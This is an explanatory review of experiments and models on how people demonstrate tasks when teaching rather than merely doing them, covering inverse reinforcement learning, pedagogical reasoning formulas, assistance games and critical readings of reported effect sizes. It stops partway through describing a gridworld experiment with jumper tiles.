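# Do people demonstrate differently when they are teaching? The experimental evidence

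## The difference between doing and showing, and how it is modelled

Teaching by demonstration, or showing, means performing a task partly or wholly so that an observer learns something, whereas doing means performing it only for its result. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner handles the raw meat, washes their hands quickly and moves on to the salad. With a complete beginner watching, the same cook might make sure that the beginner sees the hand-washing. The chicken comes out the same, but the beginner can now work out that raw meat must not touch the other food.

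Experiments on whether people behave like the second cook address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether demonstrators change their behaviour when they want a learner to understand, whether the change helps the learner, and whether the learner gains anything further from knowing that the demonstrator is teaching. A yes to one does not settle the others. A cook could exaggerate the scrubbing and the beginner could still wrongly conclude that clean hands improve the flavour. A beginner could also learn more from exaggerated scrubbing simply because it is easier to see, without realising that the cook is teaching.

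### Inferring what someone wants

Much of this research describes the thing to be learned as a reward function, a rule that says how good or bad each state or action is for the person acting. A simple one for chess gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The cook's would include a large penalty for raw juice on the lettuce and a small one for every minute spent. Observers cannot see the reward function, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

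Inverse reinforcement learning does this systematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program knows or receives the rewards and learns by trial and error how to collect them. In inverse reinforcement learning, it starts from the behaviour and infers which rewards would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The method is appealing for tasks like clearing a table, which almost anybody can do but nobody knows how to describe with the right reward function. A machine that has inferred the rewards can also cope with a table it has never seen, which is harder for a machine that has only copied movements. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, and improved the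 quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Those travellers were presumably trying to get somewhere, not to teach Google anything, and inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes this of demonstrators. Under that assumption, it can be hard to tell what a demonstrator wants, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who always drives along the coast may like the view or dislike the traffic inland. A demonstrator who wants the observer to know which can choose a trip that distinguishes the two explanations.

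### The formulas

Ho and colleagues begin with a person who is doing. In each state s, such as a position on a board, the person has a choice of actions a. Let Q(s, a) stand for the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, if the reward function is R. The probability of each action is

Doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in that state. This is a softmax rule: better actions are likelier, and worse ones keep some chance. The number λ sets how large that chance is. Suppose one step costs nothing and the only alternative costs 2 points. With λ = 0.5 the person takes the costly step about 2% of the time, with λ = 1 about 12%, and with λ = 2 about 27%. (Some papers multiply Q by a number β instead of dividing by λ, so that a large β means a careful chooser.) Economists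 use the same formula for a different reason, Rawat and Rust explain. They suppose that people do choose the best action, but on the basis of things that the observer cannot see.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions gives the probability of a whole demonstration j, written Doing(j | R). A literal learner, who interprets every action as doing, runs this backwards with Bayes' rule:

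Literal(R | j) = Doing(j | R) × P(R) ÷ Σ Doing(j | R′) × P(R′)

Here P(R) is the probability the learner gave R before watching, and the sum covers every reward function R′ the learner considers possible. The learner works out how likely the demonstration would be under each one, and shifts belief towards those that make it likely.

Someone who is showing thinks about that learner when choosing what to do. Ho and colleagues make the probability of a demonstration proportional to the literal learner's resulting belief in the truth, raised to a power α:

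Showing(j | R) = Literal(R | j)^α ÷ Σ Literal(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all the demonstrations j′ that the person could give. With α = 1, the person is twice as likely to give a demonstration that leaves the learner twice as confident in the truth; with α = 2, they are four times as likely. As α grows, the person becomes increasingly likely to choose the most informative demonstration.

One more step gives the pragmatic learner, who assumes that the demonstrator chose the actions to inform and interprets them accordingly. The calculation is the literal learner's, with showing put in the place of doing:

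Pragmatic(R | j) = Showing(j | R) × P(R) ÷ Σ Showing(j | R′) × P(R′)

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) compares how people interpret demonstrations to how they understand speech. If a friend says they ate "some of the pizza", the statement is literally true even if they ate all of it. The listener still expects leftovers, because a friend who wanted to be informative and had finished the pizza would have said so. Ordinary doing has the same role in demonstrations as literal meaning has in language.

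### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate these rules with a walk. A learner knows that pavement is always fine to walk on but not whether grass is, and starts out giving "grass allowed" and "grass forbidden" equal probability. There are two equally good routes, one over each surface. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a walker who is doing rather than showing never makes a mistake.

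If the grass is allowed, this walker has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. If it is forbidden, the walker always takes the pavement. A literal learner who sees someone on the grass therefore knows that it is allowed. A learner who sees someone on the pavement reasons that the walker would take it with probability 1/2 if the grass were allowed and 1 if it were forbidden, and so gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

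A walker who is showing, with α = 1, chooses each route in proportion to the belief in the truth it would give the literal learner. When the grass is allowed, that belief is 1 if the walker takes the grass and 1/3 if the walker takes the pavement, so the walker takes the grass 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 of the time. When the grass is forbidden, the walker still keeps to the pavement. A pragmatic learner therefore knows that the walker takes the pavement with probability 1/4 if the grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden. After seeing the walker take the pavement, this learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 1/5. Taking the pavement is now stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden, because a helpful walker would probably have used the grass if it were allowed.

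Larger values of α strengthen this effect. For any α, the walker takes an allowed lawn with probability 3^α ÷ (3^α + 1), and a pragmatic learner who sees the walker take the pavement believes the lawn is allowed with probability 1 ÷ (3^α + 2).

| Walker | Chance of taking the grass when it is allowed | Belief in "grass allowed" after seeing the pavement, for a learner who expects this walker |
|---|---|---|
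| Doing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Showing, α = 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| Showing, α = 2 | 9/10 | 1/11 |
| Showing, α = 3 | 27/28 | 1/29 |

In the limit, the walker always takes an allowed lawn and the learner's belief falls to 0, the case Milli and Dragan illustrate. This result depends on the learner correctly expecting the walker to be either doing or showing. A pragmatic learner infers too much from the walker's choice of the pavement if the walker is merely doing, while a literal learner infers too little if the walker is showing.

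The example also suggests how large an effect to expect for each of the three questions. Going from doing to showing (α = 1) raises the use of an allowed lawn from 1/2 to 3/4. Suppose the learner then has to guess the rule, and the grass is allowed in half of all cases. A literal learner guesses right 3/4 of the time after watching someone doing, and 7/8 of the time after watching someone showing. Telling the learner that the walker was teaching changes none of these guesses, because walking on the grass still means it is allowed and taking the pavement still suggests it is forbidden. It only raises the learner's confidence that the grass is forbidden, after seeing the walker take the pavement, from 2/3 to 4/5. So even where the model holds perfectly, the benefit of knowing that someone is teaching can be the smallest of the three effects, and an experiment that counted only correct answers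 could miss it.

The literal learner's belief does not rise above 2/3 even when the walker makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove a general version of this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Suppose the true goal makes k actions equally good, and a rival goal makes m actions equally good, including those k. If the learner starts with belief b in the true goal and sees one of the k shared actions, then as the demonstrator's choices approach perfection, the literal learner's belief in the true goal approaches m × b ÷ (m × b + k × (1 − b)). With k = 1, m = 2 and b = 1/2, this gives the 2/3 in the pavement example. A pragmatic learner can exceed this limit when the demonstrator's most informative actions differ from goal to goal.

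These models assume that the demonstrator knows which possibilities the learner is considering and how probable each one seems to the learner, which people outside an experiment can only guess. The 2016 showing formula also does not directly penalize effort, so a long, roundabout demonstration would count as good if it were informative. Ho and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the length of the demonstrations the model considers. Their 2020 version is more realistic because it lets the demonstrator pursue the task and the teaching together, as a father does when he ties his daughter's shoes and wants her to learn how. Milli and Dragan write such a demonstrator's reward as the ordinary reward of the task plus κ times the increase in the literal learner's belief in the truth, so κ = 0 describes someone who is simply doing the task.

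In principle, the reasoning could continue to a demonstrator who plans for a pragmatic learner, a learner who expects that, and so on. Ho and colleagues stop after the first few layers, where models of this kind have had most of their success in predicting behaviour.

### Why it matters to machines: assistance games

The distinction matters in practice when the learner is a machine that will act on what it infers. An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine must learn it from the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the title as its name. They observe that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee, and that it would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is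 and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a person in such a game can have a reason to show without caring about teaching for its own sake. In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51, someone who was only doing would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations like this, whatever assumptions about users are built into the software.

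Simulations suggest that the possible gains are large. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulated a kitchen in which a robot had to work out which of four recipes a person was cooking. The pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the person chose informative actions and the robot interpreted them pragmatically, compared with 46% when the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot reasoned literally. The simulated people were programmed to follow the model, so these figures show how much a robot could gain if real people demonstrate in the way the model describes. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they do.

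*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to an environment with around 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for games that the person and the assistant play repeatedly.

### How to read the effect sizes

Experiments on doing and showing mostly report the size of a difference in one of two ways. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, they usually use the odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a fair coin has odds of 1 for heads. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups.

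For common outcomes, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of probabilities, though the two are easily confused. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial in which 73.8% of people with a fever took a malaria test when it was subsidised, and 51% when it was not. With the subsidy, the probability was 1.45 times as high and the odds were 2.7 times as high. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a learner's accuracy from 75% to about 82%, and an odds ratio of 1.14 would raise it to about 77%. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.40 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. *Communication in Action* describes a coefficient of that size as a 1.5-fold increase in accuracy, but a 1.5-fold increase from 75% would exceed 100%.

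For quantities such as time or distance, the usual measure of effect size is the standardised difference, or Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups follow a bell curve with equal spread, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 56%, 64% and 71% of the time at these values. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the labels arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. He also explains that when a paper reports only a t-test between two equal groups, d can be recovered by doubling the t-value and dividing by the square root of the total number of people. For example,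 a t of 3 from 60 people gives a d of about 0.77.

Some studies compare each person with themselves, for instance a musician playing the same piece once alone and once for a pupil. Researchers often calculate the effect size, d, for these studies by dividing the average change by the spread of the individual changes, which can be much narrower than the spread between people. If the two measurements correlate at 0.9, the same average change gives a d more than twice as large as in a comparison of separate groups. The two kinds of d are therefore not comparable without a correction.

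Sample size also affects how accurately a study measures an effect. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, drew 30 men and 30 women from a national survey of 19-year-olds and found a d of 0.86 for the difference in height, compared with 1.03 in the larger survey sample. With 30 people in each group, an experiment has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of medium size. Small studies that detect an effect tend to be those in which chance exaggerated it, and journals favour positive results, so a first small study is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

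## Choosing examples to teach a concept: the rectangle game

A person who demonstrates a task has to complete it as well as inform the observer. Psychologists can study the informing separately by having teachers only choose examples. Ho and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to convey the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct, but the second is more helpful because it rules out more alternatives, such as "even numbers below ten".

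Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, tested whether people choose examples in this way. In their rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and clicks on points, which turn into green circles if they are inside the rectangle and red crosses if they are outside it. The learner sees only the marked points and has to draw the rectangle. The 73 participants, undergraduates at the University of Louisville, played without partners. Of these, 18 taught and then learned, 26 only learned, and 29 were controls who learned without a teacher. The main analysis covers rounds with two points.

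Teachers placed most of their inside points in the corners of the rectangle. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into nine equal areas and compared the density of points in the four corner areas with the density in the other five. An even spread would have given 0.50 for each, but the density was 0.87 in the corners and 0.13 in the rest, so roughly 84% of the inside points fell in 44% of the rectangle. Outside points clustered just beyond the edge, with a density of 0.97 in the nearest of three bands.

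For the learning task, the experimenters generated the points from a set of patterns but told the first two groups that a teacher had chosen them. When both points were inside the rectangle, these learners tended to draw rectangles with the points in their corners. Relative to an even spread, the effect size (d) was 1.9 for those who had taught first and 1.1 for those who had not. In the control group, d was 0.2 and not significant. Each d is the reported t-value divided by the square root of the number of people.

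However, the control group is a weak comparison because its members did not see the same points. They clicked on two points they chose themselves and then found out whether these were inside the rectangle. They could hardly aim for the corners without knowing where the rectangle was, so the groups differed in how the points were chosen as well as in what people believed about them. Shafto and colleagues also compared each group with an even spread rather than with the other groups, and they measured where the points lay in the learner's rectangle rather than whether the rectangle was correct.

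When one point was inside and the other outside, only the learners who had taught first put the inside point in a corner more often than an even spread would. Those who had heard about a teacher did so less often, like the control group. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught may remember which examples they chose, so they don't have to work out a teacher's reasoning from scratch.

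### Why opposite corners are the best choice

Shafto and colleagues model the board as a 6 × 6 grid with 196 possible rectangles, from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5. If the true rectangle is 3 × 3 and covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4, any rectangle that contains two of its opposite corners must contain all of it, which leaves 25 possibilities. Two corners on the same side leave 40 or 50, and the middle square with one of its direct neighbours leaves 70 or 80. A literal learner divides belief equally among the remaining rectangles, so opposite corners give the true one a probability of 1/25. No other kind of pair inside the rectangle gives it a higher probability, so the showing formula makes a teacher more likely to choose opposite corners.

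The literal learner considers the 24 larger rectangles just as likely as the tightest one. But a learner who considers how the teacher chose the examples would draw the tightest, because a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would probably have marked that rectangle's corners instead. Shafto and colleagues work through this reasoning in a smaller game with three squares in a row. A hidden segment covers one square, two neighbouring squares or all three, which makes six possibilities. The teacher reveals two squares and whether each is inside the segment.

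If the segment covers all three squares, revealing both ends makes the literal learner certain of it. Revealing the left and middle squares leaves the learner's belief in the true segment at 1/2, because the segment could end at the middle square. Revealing the middle and right squares also leaves it at 1/2. With α = 1, the teacher reveals the ends with probability 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1/2, and each of the other pairs with probability 1/4. If the segment covers only the left and middle squares, every pair leaves the literal learner's belief in the true segment at 1/2, so the teacher reveals each pair with probability 1/3.

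Suppose a pragmatic learner sees that the left and middle squares are inside. The probability that the segment stops there is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, or 57%, compared with 50% for the literal learner. It rises to 67% with α = 2 and 77% with α = 3. So the tightest fit is a good guess if teachers strongly prefer informative examples, but it isn't certain. A learner who assumed nothing about the teacher would need six well-placed points to be certain about a rectangle: two in opposite corners and one just beyond each side.

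The result also depends on the number of rounds of reasoning. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 and repeat the teacher's and learner's calculations until the answers stop changing. In the three-square game, this brings the learner's belief back to 50%, because a teacher with a two-square segment becomes more likely with each round to reveal the two end squares instead, one inside the segment and one outside.

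### Typical examples and causes

Many concepts have no sharp boundary. To study how people teach these, Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students at Berkeley 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 mm long. Most lines were of medium length. The students had to pick three cards that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Random draws would mostly produce three medium lines, but nearly half of the students picked a short, a medium and a long one, as the model predicts. The model fitted the students' choices far better than random sampling did.

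Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that teachers had picked and others saw random ones, and the experimenters separately varied whether they described the cards as a teacher's choice or as random. This design tests what learners gain from knowing that someone is teaching better than the rectangle game does. People who believed that a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lines, with a d of about 0.7. But a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. The narrowest range came from people who saw random cards and wrongly believed that a teacher had picked them.

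The third task was about causes. Students saw three events, and teachers chose two of them to switch on so that a learner could see what else happened. Across the six possible pairs, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's choices was between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the causal structure. Shafto and colleagues did not adjust α to get these correlations.

Learners in this task can use a teacher's intention to interpret ambiguous evidence. Suppose the teacher switches on event 1 twice, and events 2 and 3 follow both times. Event 1 might cause both of the others directly, or it might cause event 2, which then causes event 3. A teacher who wanted to convey the chain would probably have switched on event 2 as well, so the repetition suggests that event 1 causes both directly. Across two ambiguous cases, learners who believed a teacher was demonstrating favoured this common-cause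 explanation more than the control group did. The difference was clear among those who had taught first (p < 0.01) and marginal among those who had not (p = 0.054).

Some demonstrations had a surprising outcome, such as a cause that worked once and then failed. After these, only the learners who had taught first drew the conclusions the model predicts. The evidence for this is fragile, because one of the two tests has 178 degrees of freedom with only 30 people, so it treated several ratings by the same person as independent.

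### Teaching more complex rules

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied concepts that are harder to identify from examples. They asked 40 online workers to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in s". The workers could make up as many examples as they liked, and gave between 1 and 13 for each rule. They labelled 6.6% of their examples wrongly.

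The counterexamples tended to be near misses, like the points just outside the rectangle. Many were also small alterations of a correct example, such as 1234 after 12345. Ouyang and Frank grouped strings within two edits of each other and found 3.27 groups per set of examples, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Teachers in the rectangle game did not pair their points this way, so the best kind of example seems to vary with the concept. Ouyang and Frank then showed each set to ten new people and concluded that a few examples can convey a complex rule, although success varied with the rule and the teacher.

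They also tested whether a learning algorithm benefits from assuming that its examples come from a teacher. A pragmatic algorithm, which made this assumption, and a literal one, which did not, each had to choose between the true rule and two similar ones. The pragmatic algorithm did at least as well in every setting they tried, and in one case gave the true rule a probability of 0.80 where the literal algorithm gave it 0.25. At α = 1, the two performed equally well. The test favoured the pragmatic algorithm, because its list of the sets of examples a teacher might give was made up of the sets people had actually given, including those in the test. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) found that a similar algorithm had no advantage over a literal one when a random process replaced the human teacher, and that its results became much more variable.

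Ouyang and Frank write that learners in the rectangle game did worse if they thought helpfully chosen points were random. But only the card task made that comparison, and it measured how broadly people generalised, not how well they did.

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, explain that when a neural network is trained jointly with the network it teaches, it typically chooses examples that work but that people cannot interpret. Training the two in turns instead can produce teaching strategies that people understand.

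### Later tests of the model

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the rectangle game. The nearest equivalent is an earlier experiment from Shafto's group, which used live pairs of students. Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, hid a boat behind three windows, with the same six possibilities as in the line game. Teachers with the largest boat revealed both ends 98% of the time. In the calculation above, α = 1 gives only 50%, and α would have to be between 6 and 7 to reach 98%. Warner and colleagues nevertheless report a correlation of 0.93 between teachers' choices and the model's predictions with α = 1. A high correlation means the model is right about which choices are more common, but its percentages can still be far off.

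For the two-window boats, no choice of windows reveals the answer. Only 3 of 15 teachers handled these boats consistently at the start, but 12 did by the end of 48 rounds, and their partners guessed these boats correctly more often as the game went on. The pairs had apparently developed conventions, which could not have emerged in the rectangle game because its participants had no partners. Learners who knew that their partner was helping were right 87% of the time. In a second experiment, learners did not know whether their partner was helping or misleading them, and those with a helpful partner were right 80% of the time. The difference shows only roughly how much knowing helps, because Warner and colleagues excluded about a third of the pairs from the second experiment.

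A larger, preregistered study supports the model but suggests it is incomplete. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns, using a single ten-bead necklace that contained all three patterns in a set. The model predicted people's necklaces better than random choice among the valid ones did. Then 295 learners tried to recover the patterns without knowing where each necklace came from. They did better with the model's necklaces than with random ones, and best with people's necklaces, whose advantage over random ones was about twice that of the model's on the scale of the statistical analysis. People's necklaces were simpler than the model's and tended to present the patterns one after another from left to right. Adding this tendency to the model improved its fit.

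Good examples can still fail if the teacher misjudges what the learner might be thinking. In *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018), 20 people taught a simple rule: a machine turns on when blocks B and E are both on top of it. On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that learners would understand at 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the letters on them had to spell an English word.

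Aboody and colleagues checked the examples with a model of a pragmatic learner. The examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were sufficient if the learner considered only 30 simple rules, but only 5 teachers gave sufficient examples if it considered 120. The model needed about one fewer example on average when it assumed that the examples came from a teacher. A new group of learners did better with the same examples after first seeing similar machines that responded only to particular blocks.

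Teachers also simplify, which the standard model cannot explain because it allows only true examples. In *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, Ham, Arumugam and colleagues point out that schools teach that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, although this is false on curved surfaces. In their simulations, such approximations are the best choice when learners can change their beliefs only a little at a time and some mistakes are less harmful than others. They have not tested this with human teachers.

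In all of these experiments, the teachers' only task was to teach. Without a learner, they would have had no reason to mark points or invent strings, so researchers could compare their choices only with chance or a model, not with what the same people do when nobody is learning. Being informative also took very little extra effort, since clicking on a corner is no harder than clicking on the middle. Shafto and colleagues contrast teaching with acting for a practical goal. Someone who just wants one of the events in the causal task to happen will switch it on directly, and an observer learns nothing about what else could have caused it. To teach the causes, that person would have to switch on other events that they have no practical use for.

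## Showing a route on a grid: how demonstrators change their behaviour

Ho and colleagues compared how people move a marker to a goal when someone is learning from them and when no one is. *Showing versus Doing* reports two of these comparisons and *Communication in Action* reports a third, all using boards of tiles called gridworlds. Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and everyone practised first. About half then played only for their own score (the Do group), while the others knew that a partner would try to learn from their moves (the Show group).

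### Three goals

In the first experiment, the marker started in the middle of a board with three goals: & at the top right, # at the bottom right and % at the bottom left. In each of the nine rounds, only one goal held the reward, and all participants knew which. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching that goal. The Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location", followed by the goal's symbol. Their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Sixty people took part, and Ho and colleagues excluded one because of missing data.

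Someone heading for & can go up and then right, or right and then up. Both routes are equally long, and both reveal the goal when the marker stops. But moving up first reveals it sooner, because only & lies in that direction, while a move to the right could also be heading for #. For the same reason, moving left first is clearer than moving down first when the goal is %. Neither first move is clearer for #, which shares one direction with each of the other goals, so the model predicted no difference between the groups in those rounds.

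In the 2016 model, the route matters as well as where it ends, because people make mistakes. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small board with two goals. Suppose that X is up and to the left of the start, Y is up and to the right, and someone who is just doing the task makes a wrong move 10% of the time. A learner who sees the marker go up and then left gives X a probability of 90%, because the person may have been heading for Y and turned the wrong way. If the marker goes left and then up, the probability is 98%, since someone aiming for Y would have to make two mistakes. Because this difference is small, a demonstrator who is showing would choose the clearer route to X only 52% of the time with α = 1, and about 69% with α = 10.

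People's preferences differed by more than that. For each of the goals & and %, the Show group took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of the three rounds (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for the Do group (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < 0.001). Ho and colleagues do not give a standardised difference, but F is the square of t when there are two groups, so d can be calculated as about 1.05. With so few people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6.

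Part of the gap comes from the Do group. The two routes to each goal are mirror images, so someone with no preference would take the clearer one half the time. The Show group was 11 percentage points above half and the Do group was 15 points below. The model does not explain why people who were only doing the task would favour the less clear routes. The two groups together took the clearer route more often for % (1.73) than for & (1.15), perhaps because people tend to move sideways first. This habit would raise one score and lower the other, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

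When the goal was #, the Show group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of the three rounds, compared with 0.26 for the Do group (p = 0.03; the derived d is 0.57). The model did not predict this difference. Ho and colleagues call the behaviour swerving. They noticed it in the plotted routes and tested it afterwards, so it needs confirmation from new data. They suggest that swerving may better signal an intention to head directly for the corner.

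Swerving would also show an observer the goal sooner. Once the marker has moved right and then down, both other goals are unlikely, whereas a marker that has moved right twice could still be heading for &. The 2016 model evaluates only complete routes, so it assigns no extra value to informing the observer early.

An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2016, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suspected that the model of doing would itself produce a lot of swerving. It would if the person chose at random between equally good moves, because half of all routes to a corner would then have more than one turn. But the Do group swerved only about 9% of the time. People who are just doing a task seem to prefer a single turn, even when other routes are equally short.

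### Safe and dangerous colours

In the first experiment, the partner only had to learn where the reward was, which any successful route would reveal. Ho and colleagues wanted the second experiment to involve knowledge the partner could use elsewhere. If a learner only has to repeat the same task on the same board, the best demonstration is usually to do it well and let the learner copy.

The new board had white tiles, which were always safe, a yellow goal worth 10 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per visit, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth 2 cents. Participants practised once with each reward function, working out by trial and error which colours were safe and then applying this knowledge to a different board.

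Ho and colleagues then told both groups which colours were safe in each round. They also told the Show group that a partner would see their moves but not their points, that the partner would have to use the same colours on another board, and that the partner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. Demonstrators never found out how their partners had done, so they could not improve by trial and error. Ho and colleagues excluded two people because of missing data, which left 29 in each group.

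Suppose orange and cyan are safe and purple is dangerous. Someone doing the task takes a short safe route, which might cross only orange tiles and leave the observer unsure about cyan. Someone showing the task can visit both safe colours, or stay on coloured tiles when there are white ones nearby. They can also loop, returning to tiles they have already visited, for example by stepping back and forth between two safe colours.

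The Show group did all of these things more. Ho and colleagues measured the variety of coloured tiles by their entropy, which is 0 if all visits are to one colour and rises as visits spread more evenly over several. Entropy averaged 0.50 in the Show group and 0.39 in the Do group, a derived d of 0.86. After reaching their first coloured tile, the Show group spent 87% of their visits on coloured tiles and the Do group 82%, a derived d of 0.82. The draft that the NIPS reviewers read had these two percentages the other way round, as one reviewer pointed out. The published order is probably right, because a later analysis of similar measures also found that the Show group visited coloured tiles more (p < 0.0001).

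People in the Show group looped more, averaging 1.38 revisits (standard error 0.22) compared with 0.10 (standard error 0.03) in the Do group. The reported t-value is 2.82, but these averages and standard errors imply a t of about 5.8. The difference is statistically significant either way, with an effect size (d) of 0.74 using the reported t-value and 1.5 using the recalculated one. Looping also varied widely within the Show group. The standard deviation was about 1.2 revisits, nearly as large as the average, so some people must have looped a lot and others hardly at all.

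The groups did not differ significantly in the points they won. The paper gives t = 0.026 and p = 0.80, which are incompatible, but a t of 0.26 would fit and lead to the same conclusion. This result helps rule out that people in the Show group simply wandered about, which would have taken them onto more dangerous tiles and lost them points. But 58 people are too few to exclude a loss of up to about half a standard deviation.

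It also means that demonstrators lost only time by doing the extra teaching. Another reviewer observed that a long route over safe tiles earned exactly as much as a short one.

### Does the model describe the routes?

Ho and colleagues fitted the formulas for doing and showing to each group's moves, separately for each of the eight reward functions. Each formula predicted its own group's moves better than the other formula did. The doing formula could allow for more random behaviour with a larger λ, but it still fitted the Show group less well, which suggests that showing is not just more random behaviour.

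The showing formula has more adjustable settings: λ, α, a maximum route length and a minimum probability for including a route. This flexibility can't be the whole reason for its success, because it would have helped with the Do group too. But the best value of α for the Show group varied from 1 to 20 across the reward functions. If α measured how strongly people prefer informative demonstrations, it should not change so much when the same people play with different safe colours.

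The 2016 formula also handles loops poorly, because it compares complete routes of limited length and some participants took more than 25 steps. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a model that plans one step at a time. Each step brings the ordinary reward plus κ times the increase in a literal learner's belief in the truth, the same formula that Milli and Dragan use. The demonstrator looks ahead to what the observer will believe, which Ho and colleagues later called belief-directed planning.

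Planning around the observer's beliefs explains why someone might loop for a while and then stop. The demonstrator may repeat a step while the observer is still unsure, then go on to the goal once the observer is convinced. If the plan depended only on the marker's position, the demonstrator would have the same reasons for acting each time the marker returned to a tile.

The model can also explain why demonstrators might want to inform early. Without a preference for earlier rewards, the changes in belief add up, so only the observer's final belief matters. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. If the observer starts by giving each of the eight reward functions the same probability, a demonstration is worth 0.875 × κ if it produces certainty in the first step, but only 0.57 × κ if it does so in the fifth. Swerving towards # on the first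 board would make sense for a demonstrator who prefers earlier rewards, although Ho and colleagues do not report testing the new model on those routes.

### One set of data in three papers

The 2018 paper states that it tested the new model on the coloured-tile data from 2016. *Communication in Action* presents what appears to be the same data again as its Experiment 1a. The description matches in every important respect: sixty people, two exclusions, 29 people in each group and 464 demonstrations. The later results for people who watched the demonstrations also have the same main coefficients as in 2018. An author's note describes the two earlier papers as preliminary versions of the work. The three papers therefore almost certainly rest on a single group of 58 demonstrators, and Experiment 1a is a new analysis of an old experiment rather than an independent replication.

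The new analysis is still useful because it compares the models more rigorously. Doing is a special case of belief-directed planning in which the demonstrator ignores the observer's beliefs, so the belief-directed model always fits at least as well. Ho and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether it fitted better than expected from its three extra parameters per person. If those parameters were useless, the test statistic would average about 3 per person. It averaged 3.5 in the Do group, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.15), and 13.5 in the Show group (p < 10^−39). The difference between the groups corresponds to a derived d of about 1.4.

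The 2018 analysis tested each reward function separately and rejected the simpler model for seven of the eight in the Show group and for one in the Do group, so the result did not depend on a single combination of colours. However, Ho and colleagues developed the new model after seeing these data, so testing it on new participants would provide stronger evidence.

### Jumping over dangerous tiles

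*Communication in Action* also reports an experiment with 80 new participants, 41 in the Show group and 39 in the Do group. The demonstrators had to convey how something works, rather than which tiles are good or bad. The board had green "jumper" tiles, which could carry the marker over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones one quarter of the time. The jumpers in a round were either all strong or all weak.

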